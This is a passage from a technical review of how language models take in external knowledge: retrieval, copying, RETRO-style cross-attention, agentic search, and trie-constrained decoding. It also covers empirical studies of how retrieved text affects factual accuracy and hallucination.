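Other designs give the knowledge its own way into the network. In the models that Yu and colleagues surveyed, the decoder computes a context vector cₜ at each step, which is an attention-weighted average over the input. Knowledge attention computes another such average, cₜᴷ, over vectors that represent the knowledge, and a small network f merges the two:

c̃ₜ = f(cₜ, cₜᴷ)

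Before writing the bridge's opening year, a decoder might put weight 0.9 on the vector for the "opened" triple and 0.1 on the vector for "construction began". It receives only the weighted average of these vectors, not the words in the triples, so it must learn to interpret that average during training.

If the knowledge is a graph, a graph encoder can supply the vectors. It starts with one vector for each entity and repeatedly updates each vector using those of the entity's neighbours. After one round, a bridge's vector reflects the river it crosses, and after two it can also reflect the country the river flows through. More recent work can use a graph network to extract the relevant information before the language model runs, as in GNN-RAG, an example given by Cheng and colleagues.

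Copying is more direct. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a summarisation model called a pointer-generator network, which can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. This is the mixture of generating and copying shown earlier, with the weight on generating now written p_gen:

p(w) = p_gen · p_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · p_copy(w)

The probability of copying a word, p_copy, is the decoder's attention weight on that word in the source. If the word occurs several times, the model adds up the weights of all its occurrences.

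Suppose such a model has the bridge record as its source and a p_gen of 0.4. Its vocabulary distribution is the original one, with 0.60 for 1934, 0.25 for 1931 and 0.15 for 1928. Its attention is 0.8 on 1931 and 0.2 on 1928. The probability of 1931 is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, while 1934 falls to 0.24 and 1928 rises slightly to 0.18. Copying favours words in the source, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

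Copying mattered most for rare names. See and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and without copying it could not write "Muhammadu Buhari", the name of Nigeria's newly elected president. It put a placeholder for an unknown word instead. CopyNet, an earlier design, scores generated and copied words together in one probability distribution, without a separate switch. Yu and colleagues describe extensions that can also copy entities and relations from a knowledge base. Current models build words from smaller pieces, so they can write almost any name without a copying mechanism.

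The largest attempt at fusion inside the network was RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, built at DeepMind. It works on chunks of 64 tokens:

1. The database stores short pieces of text, each with its continuation, and an embedding of the piece as its key.
2. When the model has finished a chunk, it looks up the pieces most similar to that chunk.
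3. A small encoder turns these pieces and their continuations into vectors.
4. While the model writes the next chunk, some of its layers attend to those vectors. This is cross-attention, because the attention runs from one text to another.

The retrieved text never appears in the sequence of tokens that the model reads, so it takes up no room in the prompt. The database for the final tests held 1.75 trillion tokens, and a lookup took about 10 milliseconds. However, if the model mentions the bridge early in a chunk, the text it retrieves about the bridge cannot influence the rest of that chunk. The first chunk therefore gets no retrieved text. The chunk after the mention attends to the retrieved text directly, and later chunks can be influenced by it through their ordinary attention to earlier text.

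A further family of methods, which includes kNN-LM, combines retrieved text with the model's output probabilities and so acts more like a soft constraint.

### Why concatenation came back

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, describe a shift from early systems with special architectures and training to later ones that added search to a powerful existing model without changing it. Anyone who can send a prompt can paste in a passage, whereas RETRO's layers have to be built into a model and trained. Ram and colleagues thought the need for retraining had held back RETRO's adoption, and they promoted concatenation partly because it works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

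There is also some evidence that RETRO's encoder and cross-attention mattered less than they seemed to. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) added both to a model with 43 billion parameters, trained the whole model on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval, and then taught it to follow instructions. With the encoder removed afterwards and passages pasted into the prompt, the results were about as good as with the encoder. This suggests that training with retrieved text had mainly taught the rest of the model to use context. But the result is less surprising because the encoder had been switched off during the instruction training, so the model had practised working without it.

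In *GPT vs RETRO*, Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev (2024) compared the two approaches more directly by giving the same five passages to ordinary GPT-style models in the prompt and to RETRO models through cross-attention. Before any further training, RETRO's original training gave it the higher average score at four of five model sizes. After light fine-tuning on each task, the ordinary models led at every size, for example by 40.85 to 34.24 among mid-sized models tuned with a common method. These were all older models, and no comparably direct test exists at the scale of today's.

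Asai and colleagues regretted the trend of pasting text in front of a prompt. They argued that the model interacts only shallowly with such text, which leaves it prone to unsupported statements and easily distracted by irrelevant passages. They wanted architectures and training that would integrate retrieval more closely with the model. In practice, closer integration has come mostly from letting the model take part in the search.

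### Longer prompts and searches by the model

Ram and colleagues limited their inputs to 1,024 tokens. Leading models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more, so a program can often include a whole report where it once had to choose a paragraph. Cutting and ranking can therefore be less precise, but search is still necessary because collections can be much larger than the input. The 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed contain about 2 billion words.

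Much recent work tries to improve the query, because a user's question may be vague or worded quite differently from the documents. Cheng and colleagues describe systems that rewrite the question or split it into smaller ones. In a method called HyDE, a model first invents a passage that might answer the question, and the system then searches for real passages that resemble it. If the invented passage gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, the error does little harm, because the system uses the passage only to find similar ones.

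A knowledge graph can be loosely or tightly coupled to the language model. KAPING and Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer, both described by Lin and colleagues, are loosely coupled. Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer turns the triples into sentences first. A single look-up is enough to find the bridge's opening year, which is one step away from the bridge in the graph. It would probably fail to find who was mayor when the bridge opened, because the mayor isn't directly linked to the bridge.

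A tightly coupled system such as Think-on-Graph can follow the path. The model looks at the relations around the bridge, chooses the one that leads to the city, and then finds the list of mayors among the city's relations. It keeps several promising paths open in case one does not reach the answer. This takes a series of model calls, whereas KAPING needs only one. An extension called Generate-on-Graph handles gaps in the graph by letting the model fill in missing triples. Those triples have the format of external knowledge but come from the model's weights, so a reader would have to check them separately.

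Models can explore databases and the web in the same way. The model writes a query in an agreed format, and a program detects it, pauses the generation and runs the search. The program appends the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It may then answer or search again. After j searches, the next token has the probability

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, K₁, …, Kⱼ)

where K₁ to Kⱼ are the results so far. This is still input fusion, because the model reads the results as text and the rule for picking tokens stays the same. What has changed is who decides what to look up, and when. An early example was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search and browse the web. Cheng and colleagues now list "agentic RAG" as a branch of the field in its own right. Some systems, such as Self-RAG and FLARE, also have explicit ways of deciding when a search is necessary.

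In the bridge example, a first search might return only the travel guide, which gives the year as 1934. The model could answer immediately, or it could search again for an official record, find 1931, and have both dates in its input when it writes the year. A fixed procedure that searches once, using only the question, can't follow up on what it finds.

The model's queries can also be wrong. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a system called TabSQLify was given a table of television seasons and asked how many consecutive seasons premiered in October. Its model wrote a database query to extract the relevant rows, then read the results. The query missed some of the rows, and the system answered 1 instead of 4. The model could not detect the mistake from the rows it received.

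## What knowledge in the input does to factual accuracy

Giving a language model relevant text usually makes its answers more accurate. The gain varies a great deal because the model may already have learned the facts in training, and the search for relevant text may return the wrong facts.

### Early results from conversation

Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested retrieval on chatbots in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of 22,311 conversations in which one of the two speakers could look things up in Wikipedia. Their chatbots were versions of BART, the small model used in the original RAG. One answered from its weights alone. The others first retrieved passages from Wikipedia and combined them using RAG-Sequence, RAG-Token or Fusion-in-Decoder.

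Researchers from the lab then rated 100 responses on topics absent from the training conversations. They counted a response as a hallucination if any part of it was factually wrong.

| System | Passages | Responses with something false | Responses with some correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
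| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In one conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote, without retrieval, that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token, which uses retrieval, gave his correct birth year, 1977, and nationality. But raters found only 71.2% of responses from RAG-Sequence, another retrieval model, engaging, compared with 85.5% of BART's. Shuster and colleagues attributed such drops to responses that stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

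The sample was small and the raters worked in the lab that built the systems, so differences of a few points between the retrieval methods mean little. BART alone trails every system with retrieval by at least 46 points, a gap too large to explain by the small sample or the choice of raters.

### How much search helps recent models

Current models store far more in their weights than BART did, so they have less to gain on familiar topics, but they still gain a lot on recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, each with its maker's own web search. Every day a program turned that day's BBC News articles, in six languages, into five-option questions about details such as a figure or a place. On the English questions, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% with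 search switched off. Random guessing would give 20%, so the chatbots could work out a fair number of answers from background knowledge.

The gains are much smaller on subjects that the web covers well. OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for long factual answers. It reports that the model in thinking mode had hallucination rates of 1.1% to 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact without browsing, and 0.7% and 0.8% with browsing.

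*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used harder material: legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, with a second model asking the follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge model looked for each source, read its full text where possible, and marked the claim as hallucinated if the citation was wrong or the source did not support the claim. In programming, the whole answer failed if it invented a package, a function or something similar.

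| Test and who ran it | Model | Error rate without search | Error rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day news in English (Suzgun and colleagues) | Grok 4 | 49% | 3% |
| FActScore biographies (OpenAI) | GPT-5, thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard, average of four fields (Fan and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| HalluHard, average of four fields (Fan and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

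Each row uses a different measure, so figures can be compared only within a row. Fan and colleagues' measure is also stricter than factuality, because it counts a true claim with a wrong citation as an error. A model without search has to recall its sources from memory, which it does badly. On the research questions, 38.6% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference without search, compared with 7.0% with search. Some of the improvement is therefore in the citations rather than the facts.

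Search did not help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, but Opus's rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%.

A related test suggests that stronger models benefit less from search results when the task depends on established facts. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave web search results to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had to find and correct hallucinations in text. All five improved, but the stronger models only marginally. Weaker models improved more, though even with search they could still trail the best models working without it.

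Newer systems have improved further, but it is harder to tell how much search contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, records substantially fewer factual errors for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. Its section on hallucinations does not separate answers with search from answers without it.

### When the search misses the fact

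Failure to retrieve the right facts already limited chatbots in 2021. Shuster and colleagues scored responses out of 100 for word overlap with the passage that the human speaker had relied on. BART scored 17.7 alone, 26.0 with retrieval, and 61.2 when the researchers gave it the right passage directly.

In the 2026 news test, most of the remaining errors also began with the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing adequate. In another 32.7%, which the researchers call source divergence, it had answered from a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English maritime sources put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that found only the English sources would get the question wrong even though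 it answered faithfully from them.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site when answering Hindi questions. The test design probably widened the gap, because the researchers sent their queries from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, and because the Hindi questions included more local stories, which were harder in every language.

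*CocoonBench* (2026) examines the same difficulty in agents that run their own searches. Its questions require evidence in several languages. In 65.7% of the failures that could be classified, the agent had not searched in all the languages it needed. In another 32.3%, it had searched in all of them but did not follow the evidence as far as the answer. Only 1.9% came after strong evidence for the answer had appeared. Agents seldom stayed in one language, and the most common mistake, at 37.8%, was to search in some of the necessary languages and then stop.

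### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

A search may return text on the right subject that doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the context. If the question is when the bridge opened, "Construction began in 1928" is insufficient, but "The bridge opened in 1934" is sufficient, although it is false. The definition allows false information so that a program can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

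Ambiguity can also make context insufficient. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the context was sufficient to answer a question. They first checked it on 115 examples that people had labelled, and it was right 93% of the time. They then applied it to three sets of questions. In one, Musique, each question requires two to four facts and comes with 20 passages, yet the context was still insufficient for 55.4% of them.

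Models from 2024 declined fewer questions when they were given passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this decrease is desirable, since the passages answered many of the questions. But when they did not, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

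The models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context, sometimes because the passages supplied the one fact they lacked and sometimes by guessing between two options. Refusing all such questions would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withheld answers that scored too low. This raised the share of correct answers among those that remained by 2–10%.

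Recent models differ in how readily they answer without evidence. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, models were given a task that would normally require search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic reports a change in the other direction. On questions it had to answer from its weights, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Neither test repeats the 2024 experiment, because neither gives the model an inadequate passage, but the results suggest that this behaviour depends on how a company trains each model and doesn't simply decline as models improve.

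### Distracting passages and long inputs

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds text that doesn't. When Shuster and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 to 25, the share of Fusion-in-Decoder's responses containing something false rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. But in Izacard and Grave's earlier work, short answers became more accurate with more passages. The task may explain the difference, since a short answer needs one fact from one passage, while a conversational reply can mix details from several.

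Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, saw a similar effect in larger models. They started with one document relevant to the question, then added four more found by a similarity search. GPT-4o and Claude Opus became less accurate overall, and more often gave an answer that came neither from their memory nor from the original document. But they also became less likely to repeat an error planted in the original document.

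The benefit of extra text is also limited. Joren and colleagues compared inputs of up to 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from the same retrieved sources. The share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly when the limit increased from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

A model may also overlook a fact in its input, especially if the fact is far from either end of a long text. Researchers call this being "lost in the middle". In the 2026 news test, the judges found that a chatbot had the right source but misread it in only 49 of 12,600 answers (0.4%). However, these were short questions about news articles, and the result may not hold for inputs of several hundred thousand tokens.

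In long conversations, the input also includes the model's own earlier answers, so errors can carry over. In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the fields that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. Rates fell in the programming conversations. Fan and colleagues think this is because those conversations started with broad requests and narrowed to specific repairs.

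### When the passage and the memory disagree

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the supplied source and the model's parametric knowledge. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931. A model that learned 1934 in training should follow a record that gives 1931, but a model that learned 1931 should not follow a travel guide that gives 1934. If a test covers only one of these cases, a model can pass it by always following the source or by always ignoring it.

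Wu and colleagues tested both cases, with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document, which gave the model's prior answer r(q). They then asked it again with a document c, which gave r(q | c). Some documents were accurate. In others the researchers had changed the answer, for instance by multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10 or moving a year by up to a century. They define two kinds of error:

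prior bias = Pr[r(q | c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong]

context bias = Pr[r(q | c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right]

The table shows which answer the models chose when only one of the two was right. The rest of the time they gave a third answer.

| Model (2024) | Only memory right: kept it | Only memory right: followed the document | Only document right: followed it | Only document right: kept memory |
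|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

All six models readily changed a wrong answer when the input corrected it. They differed much more in how often they kept a correct answer when the input contained a false correction. GPT-4o, a stronger model than most of the others, changed its correct answer in 60.8% of these cases.

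These rates can be used to estimate how reliable documents must be to improve accuracy. Suppose that either the model's memory or the document is right, but not both, and that the document is right in a share s of cases. GPT-4o then answers correctly with probability 0.903s + 0.327(1 − s), compared with 1 − s from memory alone. The document helps on average if s is above about 0.43. For Claude Opus, which resists false documents better, the threshold is about 0.32. A model that always followed the document would need 0.5. The exact thresholds for GPT-4o and Claude Opus depend on the errors that Wu and colleagues planted, and errors in real documents may be different.

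Models were least likely to adopt a value from a document when it was implausible. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 30 mg when given the accurate document and 45 mg when given an altered one, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Small errors are therefore more dangerous than large ones. A travel guide that misdates the bridge by three years would probably lead to a wrong answer more often than one that misdates it by a century. Models also adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer, and some decoding methods use such probabilities to settle conflicts.

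More recent models also tend to follow what they read, as they did with Kochelka and colleagues' false triples, though that task did not ask them to judge the facts. In the news test, the judges attributed 8.2% of errors to a chatbot overriding its evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and below 10% for each of the others. Overriding the source is not always a factual mistake. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, and the scoring counted the standard figure of 4,096 km as wrong because it belonged to a different option.

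The user's question is also part of the input, and it can contain a false statement. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each question they tested and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the article had attributed the figure, 53%, to a different organisation. Four chatbots answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4). GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%.

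Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed it out in 78% of cases but chose the correct option in only 46%, while Grok 4 noticed it in 59% and scored highest. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so the scores are much lower than they would be for ordinary users' mistakes.

### Errors in assistants that people use

The largest field study of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, the separation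 of opinion from fact, and context.

The EBU and BBC report that 45% of responses had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, such as attributing an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of responses.

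The best four chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study answered more than 90% of questions correctly, only a few months after the 45% result. The results differ mostly because the studies defined an error differently. The journalists judged whole written responses, so a response with the right facts could fail for a misleading attribution. Suzgun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that each tested one detail and listed the correct answer among the options.

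When Suzgun and colleagues removed those options from one day's questions and had the chatbots answer in their own words, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. That means about 29% of answers were wrong, which is closer to the 20% in which the journalists found accuracy problems. The EBU study did not test the same assistants with search turned off, so it measures how reliable they were but not how much search contributed.

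### Is retrieval now the main source of error?

Suzgun and colleagues argue that better indexing and ranking of pages should now help more than changes to the model, because a chatbot that finds the right source almost always extracts the right answer. In their data, the two retrieval categories account for 71.5% of errors, or 8.5% of all answers, while other errors affect 3.4% of answers. Results from CocoonBench also support this view, since nearly all of its agents' failures came before they had seen strong evidence. Joren and colleagues found that, with sufficient context, the large models of 2024 answered well, while smaller ones still often hallucinated or declined to answer. This is a reason to expect retrieval to account for a larger share of errors as models improve.

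Longer answers are a problem for this argument. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with search gave a faulty reference for only 6.4% of its claims, but the cited source failed to support 51.6% of them. For Opus, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Both models usually cited a real paper but often attributed things to it that it did not contain. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so in many cases they may have seen little more than an abstract. That is partly a retrieval failure, but a model with only an abstract could still have limited its claims to what the abstract supported.

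Newer models have also made far fewer errors than older ones when both could search. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts with browsing enabled. GPT-5 in its thinking mode made at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, o3. Both models had access to the same web, so the difference suggests that retrieval was not what limited accuracy, unless GPT-5 was also better at searching.

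That possibility weakens the distinction between a retrieval failure and a model failure. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot itself writes the search queries and chooses among the sources, so their categories do not cleanly separate the search engine's errors from the model's. The three judges were also unanimous on only 54.5% of the errors. In CocoonBench, the most frequent failure was that an agent stopped searching too early, which a better index would not necessarily prevent. Missing evidence is mostly a fault of the search when a program searches once with the user's own words, but if the model runs the search, a better model may find the missing page.

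## Decoding that allows only text found in a knowledge source

A model with the bridge record in its prompt can still write 1934, because input fusion only makes the wrong year less likely. A hard constraint rules out that year. At each step, a program looks up which tokens can come next in the knowledge source and blocks all others. The resulting text always matches something in the source, but the model still has to pick the right part.

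### Masking and tries

Programs usually store probabilities as logarithms, because multiplying many small numbers soon gives values too small for a computer to represent. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a program forbids, or masks, a token by setting its log-probability to minus infinity. The program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. In the bridge example, permitting only the record's years leaves 0.25 for 1931 and 0.15 for 1928, and dividing both by 0.40 gives the 0.625 and 0.375 shown earlier. The model can still choose the wrong year from those in the record.

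A list of years loses the connection between each year and what happened in it. A trie, or prefix tree, can keep that connection by storing whole facts. Every path from its root is one permitted sequence, and sequences that begin the same way share the start of their path. Suppose the record contains the facts "bridge | construction began | 1928", "bridge | opened | 1931" and "bridge | crosses | river", and each part is a single token. The trie then permits the following.

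| Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | bridge |
| bridge | construction began, opened, crosses |
| bridge, construction began | 1928 |
| bridge, opened | 1931 |
| bridge, crosses | river |

Once the model has written "bridge, opened", 1931 is the only permitted token, so its probability is 1. The model makes its choice one token earlier, when it picks the relation. If it gives "opened" a probability of 0.6, "construction began" 0.2 and "crosses" almost nothing, masking raises the first two to about 0.75 and 0.25. The model would then write a true fact that doesn't answer the question about a quarter of the time. But a relation is often easier to choose than a year, because the question's wording usually suggests it.

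### From required words to article titles

Early constraints on decoding required certain words instead of forbidding others. They relied on beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial texts by a token and keeps the most probable results. In 2017 and 2018, researchers in machine translation and image captioning adapted it to find a probable sentence that contained words chosen in advance, such as a technical term with a fixed translation. This method, called lexically constrained decoding, does little for factual accuracy because the rest of the sentence is unrestricted. For example, a sentence required to include "1931" could say that construction began that year when it didn't.

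In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) instead required the whole output to come from a list. Their system, GENRE, receives a text in which one name is marked and writes the title of the Wikipedia article about the person or thing named. It is a fine-tuned version of BART, the small model behind the original RAG. GENRE's trie holds about 6 million titles and takes up about 600 megabytes. Titles average six tokens, so writing one takes only a few steps, however long the list is.

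Adding a title to the trie is enough to make a new article available. De Cao and colleagues tried this with 50 articles created in 2020, after GENRE's training data ended. GENRE identified all 19 whose titles exactly matched the names in the text, and 14 of the other 31.

On six standard test sets, GENRE's average F1 was 79.6 without any constraint. Using a trie of every Wikipedia title to rule out titles that don't exist raised it to 85.1, and limiting the trie to a short list of candidates for each name raised it to 88.8. The remaining errors were real titles of the wrong articles.

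The entries also have to be text the model can interpret. When De Cao and colleagues trained GENRE to write a numerical code for each article instead of its title, its score on a separate test fell from 88.8 to 68.5. A trie only narrows the options, so the result depends on how well the model's probabilities distinguish between those that remain.

GENRE can also process a whole document. It copies the text, puts brackets around each name it recognises, and writes the matching title after the name. The title trie restricts the output only while GENRE is writing a title. Later systems switch a constraint on and off in the same way so that a model can combine facts from a database with its own reasoning.

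### Paths through a knowledge graph

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, applied the method to knowledge graphs. Their system, GCR, answers questions whose answer may lie several triples away from the entity in the question. It works in four steps:

1. A program finds the question's entities in the graph and collects every path of up to two triples that starts from them. One such path might lead from a bridge to its city, and from the city to its mayor.
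2. The program writes each path as text, splits it into tokens and stores it in a trie.
3. A small language model writes a path under the constraint. When the path is complete, the constraint ends and the model writes a candidate answer freely. Beam search produces ten pairs of a path and an answer.
4. A general model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and the ten pairs and writes the final answer, again without a constraint.

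The constraint function C checks whether the tokens written so far are the beginning of some path in the collected set W:

C(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) = 1 if a path in W begins with w₁, …, wᵢ, otherwise 0

For a question q, the probability of a path w followed by a candidate answer a is then

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) · ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

C applies only to the tokens of the path. The factor for the candidate answer, P(a | q, w), comes from ordinary decoding, and the last step is input fusion. Luo and colleagues say GCR has "zero hallucination", by which they mean that every path is in the graph. The final answer can still be wrong, and so can the graph, as they acknowledge.

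They tested GCR on WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), two sets of questions about Freebase, a large graph of general facts. Their main measure, Hit, counts a question as correct if any right answer appears among the predictions. With the constraint, every path existed in the graph, as the method guarantees. When they removed it, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that existed, yet Hit barely changed. On WebQSP, both Hit and the share of correct answers with an existing path fell.

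On CWQ, then, the constraint made the stated reasoning real without making the answers more accurate. For a WebQSP question about where the American football player JaMarcus Russell was from, the model without the constraint wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. With the constraint, both the path and the answer gave Mobile. In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the CWQ result as evidence that the two measures assess different properties. A real path still helps a reader check the answer, whereas an invented one would mislead them.

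Accuracy depended far more on which paths the small model chose. Luo and colleagues tried several models in that role, keeping the constraint and having ChatGPT write the final answer each time.

| Model choosing the paths | Hit on WebQSP |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 28.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not fine-tuned | 38.53 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, fine-tuned | 87.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.74 |

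ChatGPT alone scored 59.3. Adding paths chosen by the 8B model without fine-tuning lowered that score by 31 points, even though every path was in the graph. Fine-tuning used about 210,000 examples built from the two question sets' training questions, each with a shortest path from the question's entity to the right answer. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters did far better than a model 140 times its size that had not been fine-tuned.

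The training partly carried over to other questions. On samples of 100 questions from three other sets, two of which used different graphs, GCR raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 85% to 92%, from 79% to 85%, and from 64% to 66%. The last set was medical, and its gain of two questions in 100 could easily be chance.

On WebQSP, GCR with ChatGPT had a Hit of 92.6, slightly above the 90.7 of the best system that puts graph paths in the prompt. That system had a slightly higher F1, which also penalises missing and extra answers, at 73.5 to GCR's 73.2. GCR led on both measures on the harder CWQ questions.

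### Facts in the middle of free reasoning

GCR builds a small trie for each question, so it first has to find the right entities in the graph. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by using one trie for all questions. It converts Wikidata, the open knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia, into more than 800 million short facts such as "Danny Boyle, date of birth, 1956-10-20". The trie takes up 95 gigabytes in an ordinary database on disk.

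The model first reasons freely about what it needs to know. When it writes the command "Fact:", the program switches on the constraint, and the model has to write one complete fact from the trie. The constraint then ends, and the model resumes reasoning. Asked when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model can first write the fact that Danny Boyle directed the film, then begin a second fact with his name. In one example, the model tried to continue "Danny Boyle" with "born", but no fact in the trie had that wording, so the constraint led it to "date of birth" instead.

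In early trials, models kept repeating the same fact. Pozzi and colleagues therefore stored the number of unused facts below each node in the trie and closed a branch when its count reached zero.

They used existing models without further training and instructed them to answer "I don't know" if they found no supporting fact. For comparison, they gave the same models the same instructions but switched off the constraint, so the models wrote their "facts" from memory. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, judged the answers. Precision is the share of given answers that were correct, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, which therefore judged its own answers.

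| Questions | Precision, from memory | Precision, ReFactX | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several linked facts) | 61.4% | 93.6% | 56.5% | 81.0% |
| Mintaka (mixed types) | 83.7% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| WebQSP | 82.1% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| A central bank's private data | 23.1% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 42.8% |

Precision rose on every set, while accuracy fell on the two that the model could mostly answer from memory. On Mintaka, the model answered about 98% of questions without the constraint but only 61% with it, and many of the missing answers would have been correct. ReFactX is therefore most useful where the model's own knowledge is poor, or where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

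The bank results also show that true facts don't guarantee a correct answer. Every fact the models generated under the constraint was in the bank's graph, yet half of Llama's answers were wrong. Counting questions were the hardest, and each of the two largest models answered less than 10% of them correctly. To say how many films someone has directed, a model has to write out every relevant fact and detect when the list is complete. Pozzi and colleagues suggest answering such questions with a database query, which can count exactly.

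The order of words within a fact also matters. A model writes from left to right, so it needs the beginning of a fact to produce the rest. The fact "*Slumdog Millionaire*, director, Danny Boyle" helps when a question names the film, but not when it names only the director and asks for his films. For the bank's data, Pozzi and colleagues added a reversed copy of each fact.

### When the fact is missing or wrong

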